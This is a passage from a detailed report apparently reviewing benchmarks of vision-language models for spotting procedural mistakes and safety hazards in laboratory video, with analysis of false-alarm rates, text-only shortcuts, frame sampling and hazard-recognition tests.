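EgoGPT had the highest accuracy of any model because it labeled almost every step "correct". Giving that answer every time would have scored even higher, at 70.5%, because that is the share of correct steps in the test. Qwen2.5-VL-7B caught almost every mistake, but it also flagged 94% of correctly performed steps as mistakes.

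The precision figures are strict because they count an alarm as false if it has the wrong label, even when the step does contain a mistake. The published results imply that roughly four in ten of GPT-4o's alarms fell on steps with some mistake. That is not much better than flagging steps at random, which would be right three times in ten.

GPT-4o recognised 70.5% of unnecessary actions but only 26.8% of omissions and 13.6% of steps done in the wrong order. It recognised only 9.6% of wrong actions, which include wrong measurements, temperatures and times, any of which can ruin a laboratory experiment. No model recognised any case in which equipment failed or a person corrected an earlier mistake. An assistant that can't recognise corrections might criticise people for making them.

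People did far better, but they still missed about a third of the mistakes. That figure is a rough estimate, because the sample had only 100 clips, of which perhaps 30 contained mistakes.

Li and colleagues did not test the strongest models of 2026, which would probably do better. But other researchers have reached similar conclusions. *Transparent and Coherent Procedural Mistake Detection* (Storks, Bar-Yossef and colleagues, 2025) called performance outside controlled tests "nonviable". *AXG-Reasoner* (Lee and Elhamifar, 2026) says that models struggle with long videos because the signs of an error are sparse, which is also true of most laboratory sessions.

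### How much does training on mistakes help?

The newest results, from November 2026, are much more encouraging. Feldman and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, on cooking videos from EgoPER. The official training videos contain no mistakes, so the team re-split the collection to put 148 videos with mistakes into the training and tuning sets.

The model processes a video as it would during live use. It checks five seconds of footage to determine whether the person has completed an action. If not, it adds another five seconds and checks again. Once an action is complete, it outputs the step's name, its start and end times, and whether the person did it correctly. It also keeps a list of its last 12 findings, because it needs a record of an earlier spill or mix-up to recognize that pouring water from one bowl to another is a correction.

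The test videos contain 621 correct segments and 73 that count as errors. Before training, the model judged 88.7% of segments correctly, about what it would have scored by calling everything correct. Its F1 score, which gives errors and correct steps equal weight, was only 8.9. Bad timing also lowered that score, since a model that timed every step perfectly and called them all correct would have scored about 47. After training, accuracy rose nine points to 97.8%, and F1 rose 75 points to 84.1. Accuracy is a poor measure of error detection when errors are rare, because a model can score well without finding any.

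The trained model was best at finding modifications, which are departures from the procedure that may not matter. It found 28 of the 33 modifications but only 11 of the 19 slips, the mistakes that defeat the purpose of a step. Nine of its 20 alarms for slips were wrong.

Two older detectors, trained only on correct videos, had F1 scores of 47.3 and 27.0 on the test videos with mistakes, compared with 86.2 for the new model. Training on examples of mistakes probably accounts for much of that gap, though the models also differ in other ways. Loginova and Keller's raters thought only half of the mistakes in this collection, EgoPER, would matter. The same five recipes appeared in training and testing, so it is still unknown whether the model would recognise mistakes in a procedure it had never seen. A laboratory could try the same approach on a few procedures that it repeats every day.

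### Why most alarms can be false

Even a detector that is right 90% of the time can give mostly false alarms. If a laboratory does 1,000 steps and 2% are wrong, a detector that judges 90% of both the wrong and the correct steps accurately would flag 18 wrong steps and 98 correct ones.

- Of the 20 wrong steps, it flags 18 and misses 2.
- Of the 980 correct steps, it flags 98 by mistake.
- It raises 116 alarms, of which 18 are real. That is 15.5%, or about 16%.

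The cause is the large number of correct steps, since a model can raise a false alarm on each one. Flagging fewer correct steps therefore helps far more than catching more errors.

| Wrong steps caught | Correct steps flagged | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| 100% | 10% | 20 | 98 | 17% |
| 90% | 1% | 18 | about 10 | 65% |
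| 90% | 0.1% | 18 | about 1 | 95% |

The 2% is an assumption, and the true share of wrong steps will vary with the person and the task. It is almost certainly lower than in benchmarks, which collect mistakes on purpose. In *EgoErrorVQA*, about 29% of the steps are wrong, so 79% of the same detector's alarms would be real. That percentage would be much lower in a laboratory where only 2% of steps are wrong.

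If each step takes 14.3 seconds, an hour of continuous work contains about 250 steps. The detector would interrupt about 29 times in that hour, and 25 of those would be false alarms, or one every two and a half minutes. Most people would soon stop listening and miss the real warnings too.

The harm from a false alarm depends on the advice that comes with it. Checking a pipette tip takes a second, while throwing away healthy cells can waste a week. An assistant could reasonably ask for a quick check when its evidence is weak, but it should have much stronger evidence before it tells anyone to start again.

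A second check would also reduce false alarms. If two detectors of this quality had to agree before raising an alarm, 62% of alarms would be real, though the pair would miss about four of the 20 errors instead of two. This works only if the two make their mistakes independently. Asking the same model twice about a tube hidden behind a hand would help very little. A second camera is more likely to help, and *IndEgo* found that an outside view can add context when the first-person view is limited.

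## How much of the score depends on the video?

Scores depend on the video much more for some tasks than for others. In *ExpVid*, removing the video barely lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score for putting steps in order, but cut its score for choosing the next step from 40.2% to 5.8%.

These results come from ablations, which measure how much a score depends on the input that researchers remove or change. They do not show how the model reached any particular answer with the full video.

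### How to answer without watching

The simplest way to answer without the video is to know how the work usually goes. Mixing tube B after spinning it in the centrifuge would stir the cells up again, so anyone who knows what a centrifuge does will guess that the person mixed it first. That guess will be right unless the person did something unusual.

A reader can guess other answers from the wording of the options. One *ExpVid* question asks what someone is doing to the wells of a plate with a pipette, and one of its four options is "Pouring fresh medium". Pipettes aren't used for pouring, so a careful reader can rule that option out. Song and colleagues audited 115 video benchmarks and found that the answer options, without the question or the video, were enough to beat chance on 78 of them.

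The answer may also have been in the model's training data, since JoVE publishes a paper with each film. Some films show the answer on screen as a caption or label. An ablation that removes the frames also removes this text, so a model that reads captions and ignores the action will appear to have followed the experiment. To limit this, Xu and colleagues cut closing slides, figures and data analysis from some of their full-length films.

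Shortcuts work well on video benchmarks in general. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 57.1% without any visual input on MMVU, a set of expert-level questions about videos from many disciplines. Song and colleagues count a benchmark as broken when a shortcut comes within five points of the score with the full video. By that standard, 35 of the 115 benchmarks were broken even when the model saw no frames. The share was 19% for benchmarks released up to 2024 and 34% for those from 2025 and 2026. Song and colleagues suspect that language models, which now write or refine many of the questions, make the answers easier to work out from the text. This gives some reason to be more suspicious of *ExpVid*, where language models drafted most of the questions, than of *BEAKER*, where people wrote them all.

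A model that receives only the question can even beat one that also receives the video. In one example from *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026), the model with the video answers that a woman did something with her hands. Systems given only the question correctly guess that she used tongs, but they would have guessed the same if she had used her hands.

### *ExpVid* without frames

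Xu and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without video frames on all eight tasks in the first two levels. The last column below, calculated from their results, shows how much of the model's lead over guessing remained without video.

| Task | Guessing | Without frames | With frames | Lead over guessing that survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the material | 25 | 33.0 | 50.1 | 32% |
| Name the tool | 25 | 21.4 | 52.6 | none |
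| Read or count a quantity | 25 | 52.4 | 65.2 | 68% |
| Recognise the operation | 25 | 63.4 | 72.6 | 81% |
| Choose the order of steps | 25 | 79.6 | 86.0 | 90% |
| List the steps shown | – | 12.5 | 50.5 | – |
| Find the missing step | 19.3 | 16.1 | 24.1 | none |
| Choose the next step | 2.2 | 5.8 | 40.2 | 9% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the results validate their vision-centred design, because video frames improved scores on every task. That conclusion is fair for naming tools, listing steps and choosing the next step, but generous for the ordering task, where nine-tenths of the lead over guessing remained without the video.

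The table also shows that models scored much higher on recognising operations than tools because the operation questions are easier to answer without the video. Without frames, Gemini 2.5 Flash already scored 42 points higher on operations. Adding the frames raised its score by 31 points on tools and only 9 on operations.

The model also did surprisingly well on quantity questions, picking the right answer more than half the time without seeing the video, even though the answer is usually a number that the viewer can read or count. Laboratory numbers follow conventions, such as plates with 12 or 96 wells, and a language model asked to invent three wrong numbers may choose less conventional ones, which could make the right answer easier to guess.

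The ablation doesn't show how often the model used the video when it had it. On the ordering task, the video must have turned a wrong answer into a right one on at least 6.4% of the questions, the difference between the two scores, and at most 20.4%, the share the model got wrong without frames. The model was right both times on at least 65.6% of the questions, and those answers don't show whether it used the footage. On the next-step task, the same reasoning gives a range of 34.4% to 40.2%, so nearly all of that score depended on the video.

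### Captions in place of video

Lin and colleagues removed the images from the 300 multiple-choice questions on still pictures in *BEAKER*. All eight models they tested then scored within six points of the 30.4% expected from guessing, so the text of those questions reveals very little about the answers. Two specialised models, Intern-S1 and ChemVLM-8B, did hardly better with the images than without, so a benchmark that requires pictures does not ensure that every model uses them.

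For the longer videos, the team did not publish a test with the questions alone, but they did test the models with captions written by chemists in place of the video. On the 50 questions about the order of events in clips of about 50 seconds, the captions raised the scores of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3.5-397B from 44–48% to 92–96%. These models can evidently put steps in order once someone has described them, so their difficulty is in identifying the steps from the frames.

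The models scored 92–96% when captions gave them excellent notes, which doesn't show that better vision alone would double their scores. The chemists watched the whole clip and combined what they saw with JoVE's transcript, so a caption may include facts that the narrator mentioned but the frames don't show. A caption also includes only the events that matter.

Another possible explanation is that the crucial moments fell between the sampled frames. Lin and colleagues tested this by varying the number of frames with Qwen3.5-397B. They used 4, 8 or 16 frames for short clips, 16, 32 or 48 for mid-length ones, and 64, 128 or 192 for long films.

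| Task | Questions | Fewer frames | Standard | More frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of events, short | 70 | 82.9 | 85.7 | 88.6 |
| Understand an operation, short | 125 | 80.8 | 79.2 | 80.8 |
| Order of events, mid-length | 50 | 54.0 | 48.0 | 52.0 |
| Follow the steps, mid-length | 75 | 61.3 | 65.3 | 60.0 |
| Order of events, long | 30 | 66.7 | 70.0 | 73.3 |
| Fill in blanks, long | 50 | 59.7 | 64.7 | 55.3 |

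Sampling more frames did not consistently improve scores. Most of the differences are tiny, and the steady rise on long films amounts to one more correct answer with each increase in frames. On mid-length clips, the model ordered events no better with 48 frames, which are only about a second apart, than with 16. Events missed between frames are therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the low scores on that task.

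The only large change was on the fill-in questions, where the score fell by 9.4 points when the model received 192 frames instead of 128. That score had a standard deviation of only 1.0 across five runs at the standard setting, so the extra frames probably lowered it, perhaps by making the useful frames harder to find. Xu and colleagues saw a similar decline on full-length films with InternVL3.5-8B, which did best with about 128 frames, but two other small models kept improving up to 256.

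Outside the laboratory, more frames often help. Song and colleagues found that adding frames raised scores by at least five points on 18 of 30 benchmarks whose videos average five minutes or more. But in a separate comparison, 11 benchmarks gained more from sharper frames and only 3 gained more from more frequent ones. Sharper frames seem more useful for reading the dial on a pipette.

Frame order may matter less than one would expect. When Song and colleagues shuffled the frames on 51 of the audited benchmarks, models kept a median of 96% of their accuracy. A model can often answer from the objects and places in the frames without using their order. Neither *ExpVid* nor *BEAKER* was published with a shuffling test, which would be very useful for both because drawing up and releasing liquid can look the same in a single frame.

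### The wrong picture

*LabOPBench* instead takes 100 organic chemistry questions and replaces each question's images with those from another question of the same type, keeping the text, background and marking rubric unchanged. For example, a question about one chromatography plate comes with a photograph of a different plate.

The eight models' average score fell from 37.5% to 19.3%. GPT-5.5 dropped the most, from 43.5% to 19.5%, and Grok 4.3 dropped the least, from 34.5% to 21.6%. A model that ignored the pictures would have scored about the same both times, so all eight were using them.

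The remaining 19.3% corresponds to an average of 0.58 points out of 3, and the rubric gives a full point for a reasonable suggestion without a correct judgement. A model could therefore reach that average by proposing a sensible check each time, without ever identifying the problem. This is one reason the 19.3% should not be read as the share that models can answer from text.

The replacement picture may also happen to show the correct answer. Thirty of the 100 questions concern thin-layer chromatography, where the same few faults recur. If the original plate and the replacement both show a solvent of unsuitable polarity, a model can earn full marks by reading the replacement correctly.

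But a wrong picture can also lower the score. A model that trusts the photograph will diagnose the wrong fault, when it might have guessed better without the photograph. A model that pointed out the mismatch would probably get no credit, although that would be the most useful reply in a real laboratory. The score from text alone could therefore be above or below 19.3%, and only a run without images would settle it.

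### When the most logical order wins

Extended reasoning can make a model rely less on the footage, as it did when Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned about the isoprene film and got the order wrong. Xu and colleagues noticed that direct answers typically began with "The video shows", while reasoned answers were framed as a search for "the most logical workflow".

The contrast in this example is not entirely clear-cut. The direct answer also included the reason that the correct option fitted the "logical progression of the experiment", so it too may have been based partly on expectations that happened to match the video.

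Reasoning did not lower scores much overall. Across all the ordering questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 86.0% without reasoning to 85.1% with it, and Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 83.7% to 84.2%. In *BEAKER*, the reasoning version of Grok 4.20 did far better on mid-length ordering than the non-reasoning version.

However, these averages are weak evidence that a model can detect errors. People in JoVE films nearly always work in a sensible order, so a model that defaults to the most logical workflow will usually be right. If someone spins tube B before mixing it, the evidence may be just two or three small frames. The model may discount those frames as misread, because mixing normally comes first, and report the normal order.

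Some evidence of this problem comes from outside the laboratory. Kulkarni and Fazli note that long chains of reasoning can draw a model's attention away from the picture and lead it to invent intermediate steps. In their comparison on HallusionBench, which tests whether a model's expectations override what an image shows, three models trained to reason before every answer scored 5.9 to 7.4 points lower than the model they were built on. The extra training may have changed other things too, so longer reasoning may not be the whole cause. Kulkarni and Fazli's own model, which chooses how to reason for each question, avoided the loss, but its gain of 0.8 points was not statistically significant.

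### Has the model met the experiment before?

The makers of closed models do not disclose their training data, so outsiders cannot check whether the leading models were trained on JoVE's films or papers. Lin and colleagues found no mention of JoVE in the technical reports of three open models. They argue that any training on JoVE matters little for *BEAKER*, because its questions and answers are new.

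That rules out a memorised answer key, but a model could still put the steps in order by remembering the protocol from the paper that accompanies a JoVE film. Lin and colleagues also cite the near-chance scores without images as support. However, those scores are for questions about still pictures from other sources, and the questions based on JoVE films were not tested without images.

The risk that a model can answer without the video is greatest for *ExpVid*'s fill-in questions about whole experiments, because the prompt gives the title of the published paper. One title names a copper-based catalyst that works with light. The question asks what the researchers used to drive a reaction, under what light, with what yield and after how long. The first answer is probably in the title, and a model that remembers the paper could fill in the rest.

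Three small open models scored near zero without frames, which shows that they need the video to answer these questions. Xu and colleagues conclude that the video is indispensable, but this may not hold for large models, which generally retain much more of their training text. The published ablation does not cover GPT-5, which had the highest score at this level, 56.4%. Running GPT-5 without frames would show how much of that score it could get from the title and its memory. Researchers could also compare a model's scores on videos published before and after its training data ends. If the model did much better on the older videos and they were no easier, memory would be the likely reason.

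### Making the video necessary

The easiest precaution is to give the questions to a model without the video before releasing them. *SuperMemory-VQA* (2026), a test of memory for first-person video, did this with Qwen3-8B, which scored 23.8%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. This suggests that the questions depend on the video, but a small model may miss clues that a stronger one would find. Song and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 for their blind test and counted the better of the two results.

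They also tried removing every question that a small model could answer from the text alone, the options alone, a single frame, 32 frames in the right order, or 32 frames in a shuffled order. This removed 76% of the distinct questions, but that isn't the share of bad questions, because lucky guesses remove good ones too. If the five tests were independent guesses among four options, they would remove 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76%, of a set with no bad questions. The tests are not independent and many of the questions did have shortcuts, so the match is a coincidence. Still, a filter like this should repeat each test with the options in a different order before removing a question.

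It is better to write questions that can't be answered from general knowledge in the first place. *DementiaCare-Bench* (2026) uses videos of people caring for patients with dementia. Without seeing any frames, Qwen3-VL-32B correctly answered 100% of the questions about what a caregiver should do in principle, but it scored 50%, the same as guessing, on whether the caregiver in the clip had responded appropriately. The laboratory equivalent of the second type of question is whether the person in the video changed the pipette tip, rather than whether people should change it.

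Without watching the video, a model can often guess whether someone changed the pipette tip, because most people do. To account for this, a researcher films a pair of clips of the same transfer, one with a fresh tip and one with the used tip, and asks the same question about both. The model earns credit only if it gets both right.

A model that always answers "yes" would score 50% on the separate clips but 0% on the pairs. A model that flips a coin would get 25% of the pairs right, and one that judges each clip correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, would get 64% of them right. Background knowledge doesn't help, because the text is identical for both clips.

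The clips must differ only in the action, which is hard to arrange. If the person always films the mistake second, the tip box will be emptier in that clip, and a model could learn to detect the mistake from the box. Researchers should vary the filming order, the person and the bench. It is easier to keep the clip and change the instruction, as Li, Jain and colleagues did with kitchen videos. The same transfer is then correct under one instruction and a mistake under another.

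Ordering questions can use the same idea. Half of the recordings would show the usual order of steps, and half would show a different order, such as spinning before mixing. Both orders would be among the answer options. If every recording showed an unusual order, a model could score well by always choosing the strangest option.

None of this helps if the model has trained on the clips and their answers. Private footage prevents that if the owners also keep the questions private and run the tests themselves. A laboratory could film its own routine work in an afternoon, and a model's score on that footage would be more relevant to that laboratory than any public score. But outsiders can't inspect private questions for the faults described above, so the owners should at least publish the model's scores both with and without the video.

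## Do these tests show that a model would recognise a hazard?

The published tests do not show that a model would reliably recognise a hazard in a laboratory. Models do well on written questions about safety rules, but they often miss dangers in pictures, and very little of the testing uses video. Some tests count spoiled samples and risks of injury together, so a good score may not mean that a model recognises dangers to people.

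### A ruined experiment, an accident and a procedure to refuse

Laboratory work can go wrong in ways that call for quite different judgements.

| What goes wrong | Example | What a model has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The experiment fails | A used pipette tip carries cells into a clean tube | Whether the work matches the protocol and good technique |
| Someone gets hurt | A chemist heats ethanol in an open beaker without goggles | What could happen, even if nothing has happened yet |
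| The procedure should not go ahead | Someone tells a robot to pour acid into a bottle of bleach, which would release chlorine gas | Whether to carry out the instruction at all |

A model that detects procedural errors compares a person's actions with the protocol, which works for the used tip. But protocols often don't mention goggles, because their writers assume that everyone in the laboratory wears them. A chemist without goggles can follow every written step and get an excellent result while risking an eye injury from a splash.

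Unsafe practices also usually leave no evidence, unlike mistakes that make an experiment fail. If nobody mixes the tube, the result will probably show it, but most people who work without goggles for a day come to no harm. A model therefore can't learn much about danger from how the experiment turned out.

A model that only looks for departures from the protocol can misjudge the work when the protocol itself is hazardous. If the protocol says to mix acid and bleach and someone refuses, the model would report the refusal as the error.

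### Safety knowledge on paper

*LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2026) tested 19 models on laboratory safety. The benchmark has 765 multiple-choice questions, 133 of them with a picture, and 404 written scenarios with 3,128 open tasks, in which a model has to list the hazards or predict what could happen. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, so the best current models would very probably score higher.

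| Test | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, text only | 86.6% | GPT-4o |
| Multiple choice with a picture | 85.0% | GPT-4o |
| List the hazards in a scenario | 67.9% | GPT-4o-mini |
| Predict the consequences | 85.9% | DeepSeek-R1 |

Listing hazards was harder than predicting consequences, at least for the best model, and models' coverage depended heavily on the kind of hazard. On average, they covered 70.3% of the most common hazards in a scenario, but only 56.4% of the most likely accidents and 52.9% of the ways someone might do the work improperly. So a model may well write that ethanol is flammable but fail to mention that someone might top up the beaker while the hot plate is on. An assistant that watches people work would need to be good at anticipating such mistakes.

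Models can score higher by listing more hazards, because longer lists match more of the reference answers. GPT-4o-mini came first largely because it named more hazards than other models. When Zhou and colleagues made every model name exactly 3, 5 or 10 hazards, GPT-4o and o3-mini overtook it. A model that named every conceivable hazard could score well on this test, but it would raise constant false alarms in a real lab.

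Models most often went wrong by focusing on a few dramatic hazards and neglecting others that were just as relevant. They also made factual errors. When asked which pair of chemicals is more toxic together than the sum of their separate effects, GPT-4o chose benzene and carbon tetrachloride because both are toxic in similar ways. The effects of that pair only add up, and the correct answer was alcohol and chlorinated solvents.

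### Hazards in pictures

Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision–Language Models* that the picture questions in *LabSafety Bench* mainly test whether a model recognises laboratory signs, and that the wording tells the model where to look. They built a harder test, LabHazVision, with 1,207 synthetic images of 362 scenarios. The model has to decide without hints whether anything in the picture is hazardous.

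The images are based on the written scenarios in *LabSafety Bench*. GPT-5 turned each scenario into a scene graph, a list of the main objects, their condition and how they relate (for example, an open bottle next to a hot plate). An image generator drew five pictures from each scene graph, and Gemini 3 Pro removed those that didn't match it. A scene counts as hazardous only if something is already wrong, such as a spill or missing eye protection.

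Chakraborty and colleagues gave models either the picture alone or the scene graph alone, without labels such as "flammable". The scores here are F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Picture only | Scene graph only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
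| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.43 | 0.88 |

About 37% of the scenes are hazardous, so a model that called every picture hazardous would get an F1 score of 0.54. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only a little higher from pictures, but it had almost no trouble when it was given the scene graph as text. Part of the difference arises because the scene graph, like a written caption, lists only what matters.

The two Gemini models' lead should be given less weight because Gemini 3 Pro decided which pictures stayed in the test. It agreed with human checkers on only 63.2% of a sample, and the pictures it wrongly rejected included a clear chemical spill and a pair of torn gloves. Removing hazards that Gemini failed to notice makes the test easier, especially for Gemini.

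Training helps small models a great deal. Chakraborty and colleagues taught Qwen3.5-2B to write out a scene graph before answering and to attend to the relevant part of the picture. Its F1 rose from 0.35 to 0.81 on synthetic scenarios it had not trained on. They also tested it on 21 real photographs, 13 of which showed a hazard. The trained model found the hazard in 7 of the 13, compared with 1 before training, and raised no false alarms on the other 8. These results are encouraging, but the model still missed nearly half the hazards, and the photographs were simpler than the synthetic scenes.

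### Sixty questions about safe practice

On *BEAKER*'s 60 safety questions about still images, the chemists averaged 95.0% and the models 41.1%. Scores varied widely between models, with GPT-5.5 at 28.3% and ACE-Brain-0-8B, a small model for robots, at 76.7%.

With so few questions, each score has a wide margin of error. For a share *p* of right answers out of *n* questions, the 95% margin is roughly

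1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For GPT-5.5, *p* is 0.283 and *n* is 60, which gives a margin of about 11 points either way, or a range from 17% to 40%. The same formula gives ACE-Brain-0-8B a range from 66% to 87%. Chance doesn't explain the difference between these two models, but it could easily explain a difference of five or ten points between two other models.

We can't distinguish GPT-5.5's result from guessing. Lin and colleagues give a chance level of 30.4% for all 300 image questions, but none for the safety questions alone. Chance on the 60 safety questions could be from 25%, if they all have four options, to about 49%, if they include nearly all of the two-option questions. The models' average of 41.1% may therefore be well above chance or slightly below it.

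GPT-5.5 scored 28.3%, which is odd because its predecessor, GPT-5.4, scored 58.3%, with 18 more right answers on the same questions. The prompts told every model to answer without reasoning, which may have hurt some models more than others. Until someone repeats the test with reasoning allowed, GPT-5.5's score is a poor guide to what it knows about safety.

It is also hard to see how ACE-Brain-0-8B could judge safety so well when it scored only 33.3% for identifying equipment and 31.7% for recognising the state of an experiment. It may have learned from similar pictures, since the images in *BEAKER* come from public collections, some devoted to safety signs and labels. The model and the benchmark also share a lead author, Ziyang Gong. None of this is evidence that the questions leaked, but the score should be checked on new questions before anyone relies on it.

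The task covers both safety and "standardization", which means whether a setup follows normal laboratory practice. A badly assembled apparatus may be dangerous or may only give poor results. The published score combines the two, so readers can't tell how many dangerous setups a model caught, even from a score of 76.7%.

### When the right answer is to refuse

*LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether a model can identify when it should not act. Its images show a workbench, a sink and a fume hood (a ventilated cabinet for work with harmful vapours), taken by cameras on a robot's head, torso and wrists. Each of the 164 tasks has one of four safety levels. The robot may carry out a harmless task and should check its work on a low-risk one. It should stop and alert someone if the risk is moderate, and must refuse if the risk is high.

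Models answered 1,439 multiple-choice questions about these scenes. In a separate open test, they had to name the unsafe factors, explain the danger and write a plan. The last column gives the share of moderate-risk and high-risk tasks that a model rated as safer than they were.

| Who answered | Multiple choice | Open safety score | Danger underestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with laboratory training | 92.0% | 87.3 | 5.5% |
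| OpenAI o3 | 78.5% | 48.5 | 45.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1% | 52.6 | 22.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4% | 53.7 | 32.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.2% | 51.2 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | 73.2% | 41.7 | 28.6% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 72.1% | 17.6 | 97.1% |

Multiple-choice accuracy was a very poor guide to the other results. The o3 model had the highest accuracy of the 25 models in the main results but underestimated the danger in almost half of the risky tasks. InternVL3.5-8B scored only six points lower on multiple choice and underestimated the danger in nearly all of those tasks. Stricter marking on the open test can't be the main reason the models scored lower there than on multiple choice, because the human participants' scores fell by less than five points.

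Sun and colleagues found that models that noticed more of the unsafe factors also judged the level of danger better. Sharper images helped models recognise hazard symbols and transparent glassware, and close-up views from the wrist cameras were more useful for judging hazards than distant views. Both findings are a problem for tests that shrink every frame to 224 by 224 pixels.

The last column covers only dangerous tasks, so a model that refused everything would look perfect on it, even though it would be useless in a laboratory. The column also combines tasks that call for an alert with tasks that call for a refusal, so it doesn't show how often a model would have gone ahead with something it should have refused.

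Refusing to help with deliberate misuse is another matter, which *SoSBench* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests with written requests in six scientific fields. People often have to reveal what they want in a written request, but a video shows only the work, and growing a dangerous microbe takes much the same flasks and incubators as growing a harmless one. A model that refuses the written request could therefore find nothing wrong in a video of the same project. None of the video benchmarks tests how models respond to deliberate misuse.

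### Safety rules for each step of a video

The same action can be safe in one step of an experiment and unsafe in the next, so a model has to identify the step shown in a video to tell whether the action is safe. Xu and Zhao (2026) built a system around this idea in *A Multimodal Framework Integrating Procedural Texts and Visual Perception for Laboratory Safety* and tried it on recordings from *ProBio*, a collection filmed around the clock in a working laboratory.

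A small video model first assigns each second of footage to one of 77 steps. On separate test clips, it was right 89.5% of the time. The system then identifies which experiment has those steps and looks up a safety sheet for the current step, which lists hazards, protective equipment and forbidden actions. A multimodal model, Qwen3-VL, checks which equipment is in view and how people are using it. Finally, the same model uses the video and all of this information to list the safety problems.

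An expert compared the lists with the problems present in 80 segments. With the video alone, Qwen3-VL missed at least part of a problem in 52 segments (65%), compared with 27 (34%) for the full system. The average score, which also penalises wrong warnings, rose from 0.44 to 0.64 with the full system.

In one segment, a person pipettes DNA into small tubes. The expert listed five problems:

| Problem | Video alone | With the safety sheet |
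|---|---|---|
| A bystander has no lab coat or gloves | Found | Found |
| The person pipetting has no goggles | Found | Found |
| The tubes have no visible labels | Missed | Found |
| The tubes stand open on the bench | Missed | Found |
| Someone briefly uses a phone | Missed | Missed |

In this segment, the safety sheet helped Qwen3-VL notice the missing labels and the open tubes. Both mainly threaten the experiment, although an open tube can also release droplets that people breathe in. The model had found the missing goggles and gloves without the sheet, so most of the improvement was in spotting risks to the sample rather than to people. Xu and Zhao don't report separate scores for the two kinds of risk, so it is unclear whether this holds for the other 79 segments.

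Looking up safety information doesn't always help. Zhou and colleagues found that a standard method of retrieving documents often made models worse at the questions in *LabSafety Bench*. Xu and Zhao probably did better because their system identifies the step before it looks anything up, so the model receives a few rules that apply rather than a lot of loosely related text. If the system misidentifies the step, however, it retrieves the wrong rules. The sheet is also least useful for dangers that its writers didn't foresee.

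The phone was in view for only a few frames, and both versions missed it. More serious hazards, such as a splash or a spark, can be just as brief.

### Where would footage of hazards come from?

Most collections of laboratory video contain few hazards because of how people choose the footage. JoVE films show approved practice, and *LabInstruct* excludes by rule any video that shows an unsafe operation or leaves out required protective measures. This rule is sensible for a benchmark about making instructional videos, but it leaves footage that can only test whether a model raises false alarms. The footage can't test whether a model notices danger, because a model that never gave a warning would be right about every clip.

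The best defence of synthetic scenes is that there is no acceptable way to film real hazards. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that taking more real photographs would require people to stage unsafe situations while safety officers supervised. That would be slow, expensive and possibly dangerous, and the institution might not allow it. Waiting to film real accidents is no better, because serious ones are rare and laboratories try to prevent them.

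This argument is convincing for fires, explosions and toxic gas, but much weaker for everyday hazards. People can safely be filmed without goggles while they pour water from a bottle labelled as acid. *FineBio* already used distilled water in place of real chemicals. Xu and Zhao didn't have to stage anything, because ordinary recordings of a working laboratory showed missing goggles, missing gloves and a phone. *LABSHIELD* offers another approach, which is to pair a dangerous instruction with a photograph of a bench where nothing has happened yet.

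Synthetic scenes also have their own faults. LabHazVision's image generator had instructions to draw safe scenes as clean, compliant laboratories, so a model could score well by treating tidiness as a sign of safety. That model might then miss a gas leak in a spotless room or raise the alarm over a cluttered but harmless bench. Adding untidy safe scenes and tidy dangerous ones to the benchmark could test for this.

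Still images leave out time as well. The team had to drop ten scenarios because one picture couldn't show the hazard, or because the hazard wasn't visible at all. Many accidents develop over several minutes, for example when someone turns on a hot plate and walks away, and a colleague then puts a bottle of solvent beside it. Synthetic video could show this, but current generators often leave out or reorder the actions in a laboratory procedure, and the danger here depends on their order. For now, filming the sequence with an unplugged hot plate and a bottle of water would be safer and more reliable.

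## Does a good score carry over to work at the bench?

A good score on a video benchmark is so far only weak evidence of good results at the bench, because very few studies have measured both. The most direct evidence comes from simulated laboratory robots. A model that spotted about 90% of failures in a test raised the robots' success rate by only about nine percentage points when it supervised them. AI models have also run machines that assembled DNA correctly, but that work did not require them to follow a video. In a large trial with people, novices who could consult language models completed the main sequence of tasks no more often than novices who had only the internet.

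### Robots that fail on purpose

*LabRobFail* (July 2026) gives both a test score and a practical result for the same model. Its recordings come from a simulated chemistry laboratory in which software makes a robot arm fail. The software starts from a correct movement, stored as a short list of positions for the robot's hand, and disturbs it in one of three ways:

- It shifts or turns the hand slightly at a chosen moment, or makes the gripper fail to respond.
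- It changes the physics, such as the friction of a surface or the thickness of a liquid, so that a grip that normally holds may slip.
- It changes the task itself by skipping a step, reversing two steps or sending the arm to the wrong reagent.

The software makes the changes itself, so exact labels take very little work to produce. Each failure also has a matching success filmed under the same conditions, which makes it harder for a model to recognise failures from the background. The collection has more than 20,000 recordings of over 70 tasks, from picking up a beaker to multi-step work with a drying oven.

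A model receives key frames from several cameras, with the frame number printed on each, and answers six questions. The first five appear below, and the sixth asks for a correction the robot could carry out. LabRobFail-VLM is a version of the open model Qwen3-VL-8B trained on these simulated failures. All scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Question | GPT-5.4, familiar scenes | LabRobFail-VLM, familiar scenes | LabRobFail-VLM, new objects and scenes | Qwen3-VL-8B, new objects and scenes |
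|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which actions did the robot perform, in what order? | 45.2 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 56.1 |
| Did anything go wrong? | 52.3 | 90.8 | 71.0 | 62.8 |
| In which frame did it go wrong? | 15.9 | 77.2 | 41.4 | 4.8 |
| How serious is the failure? | 47.1 | 83.2 | 46.0 | 43.3 |
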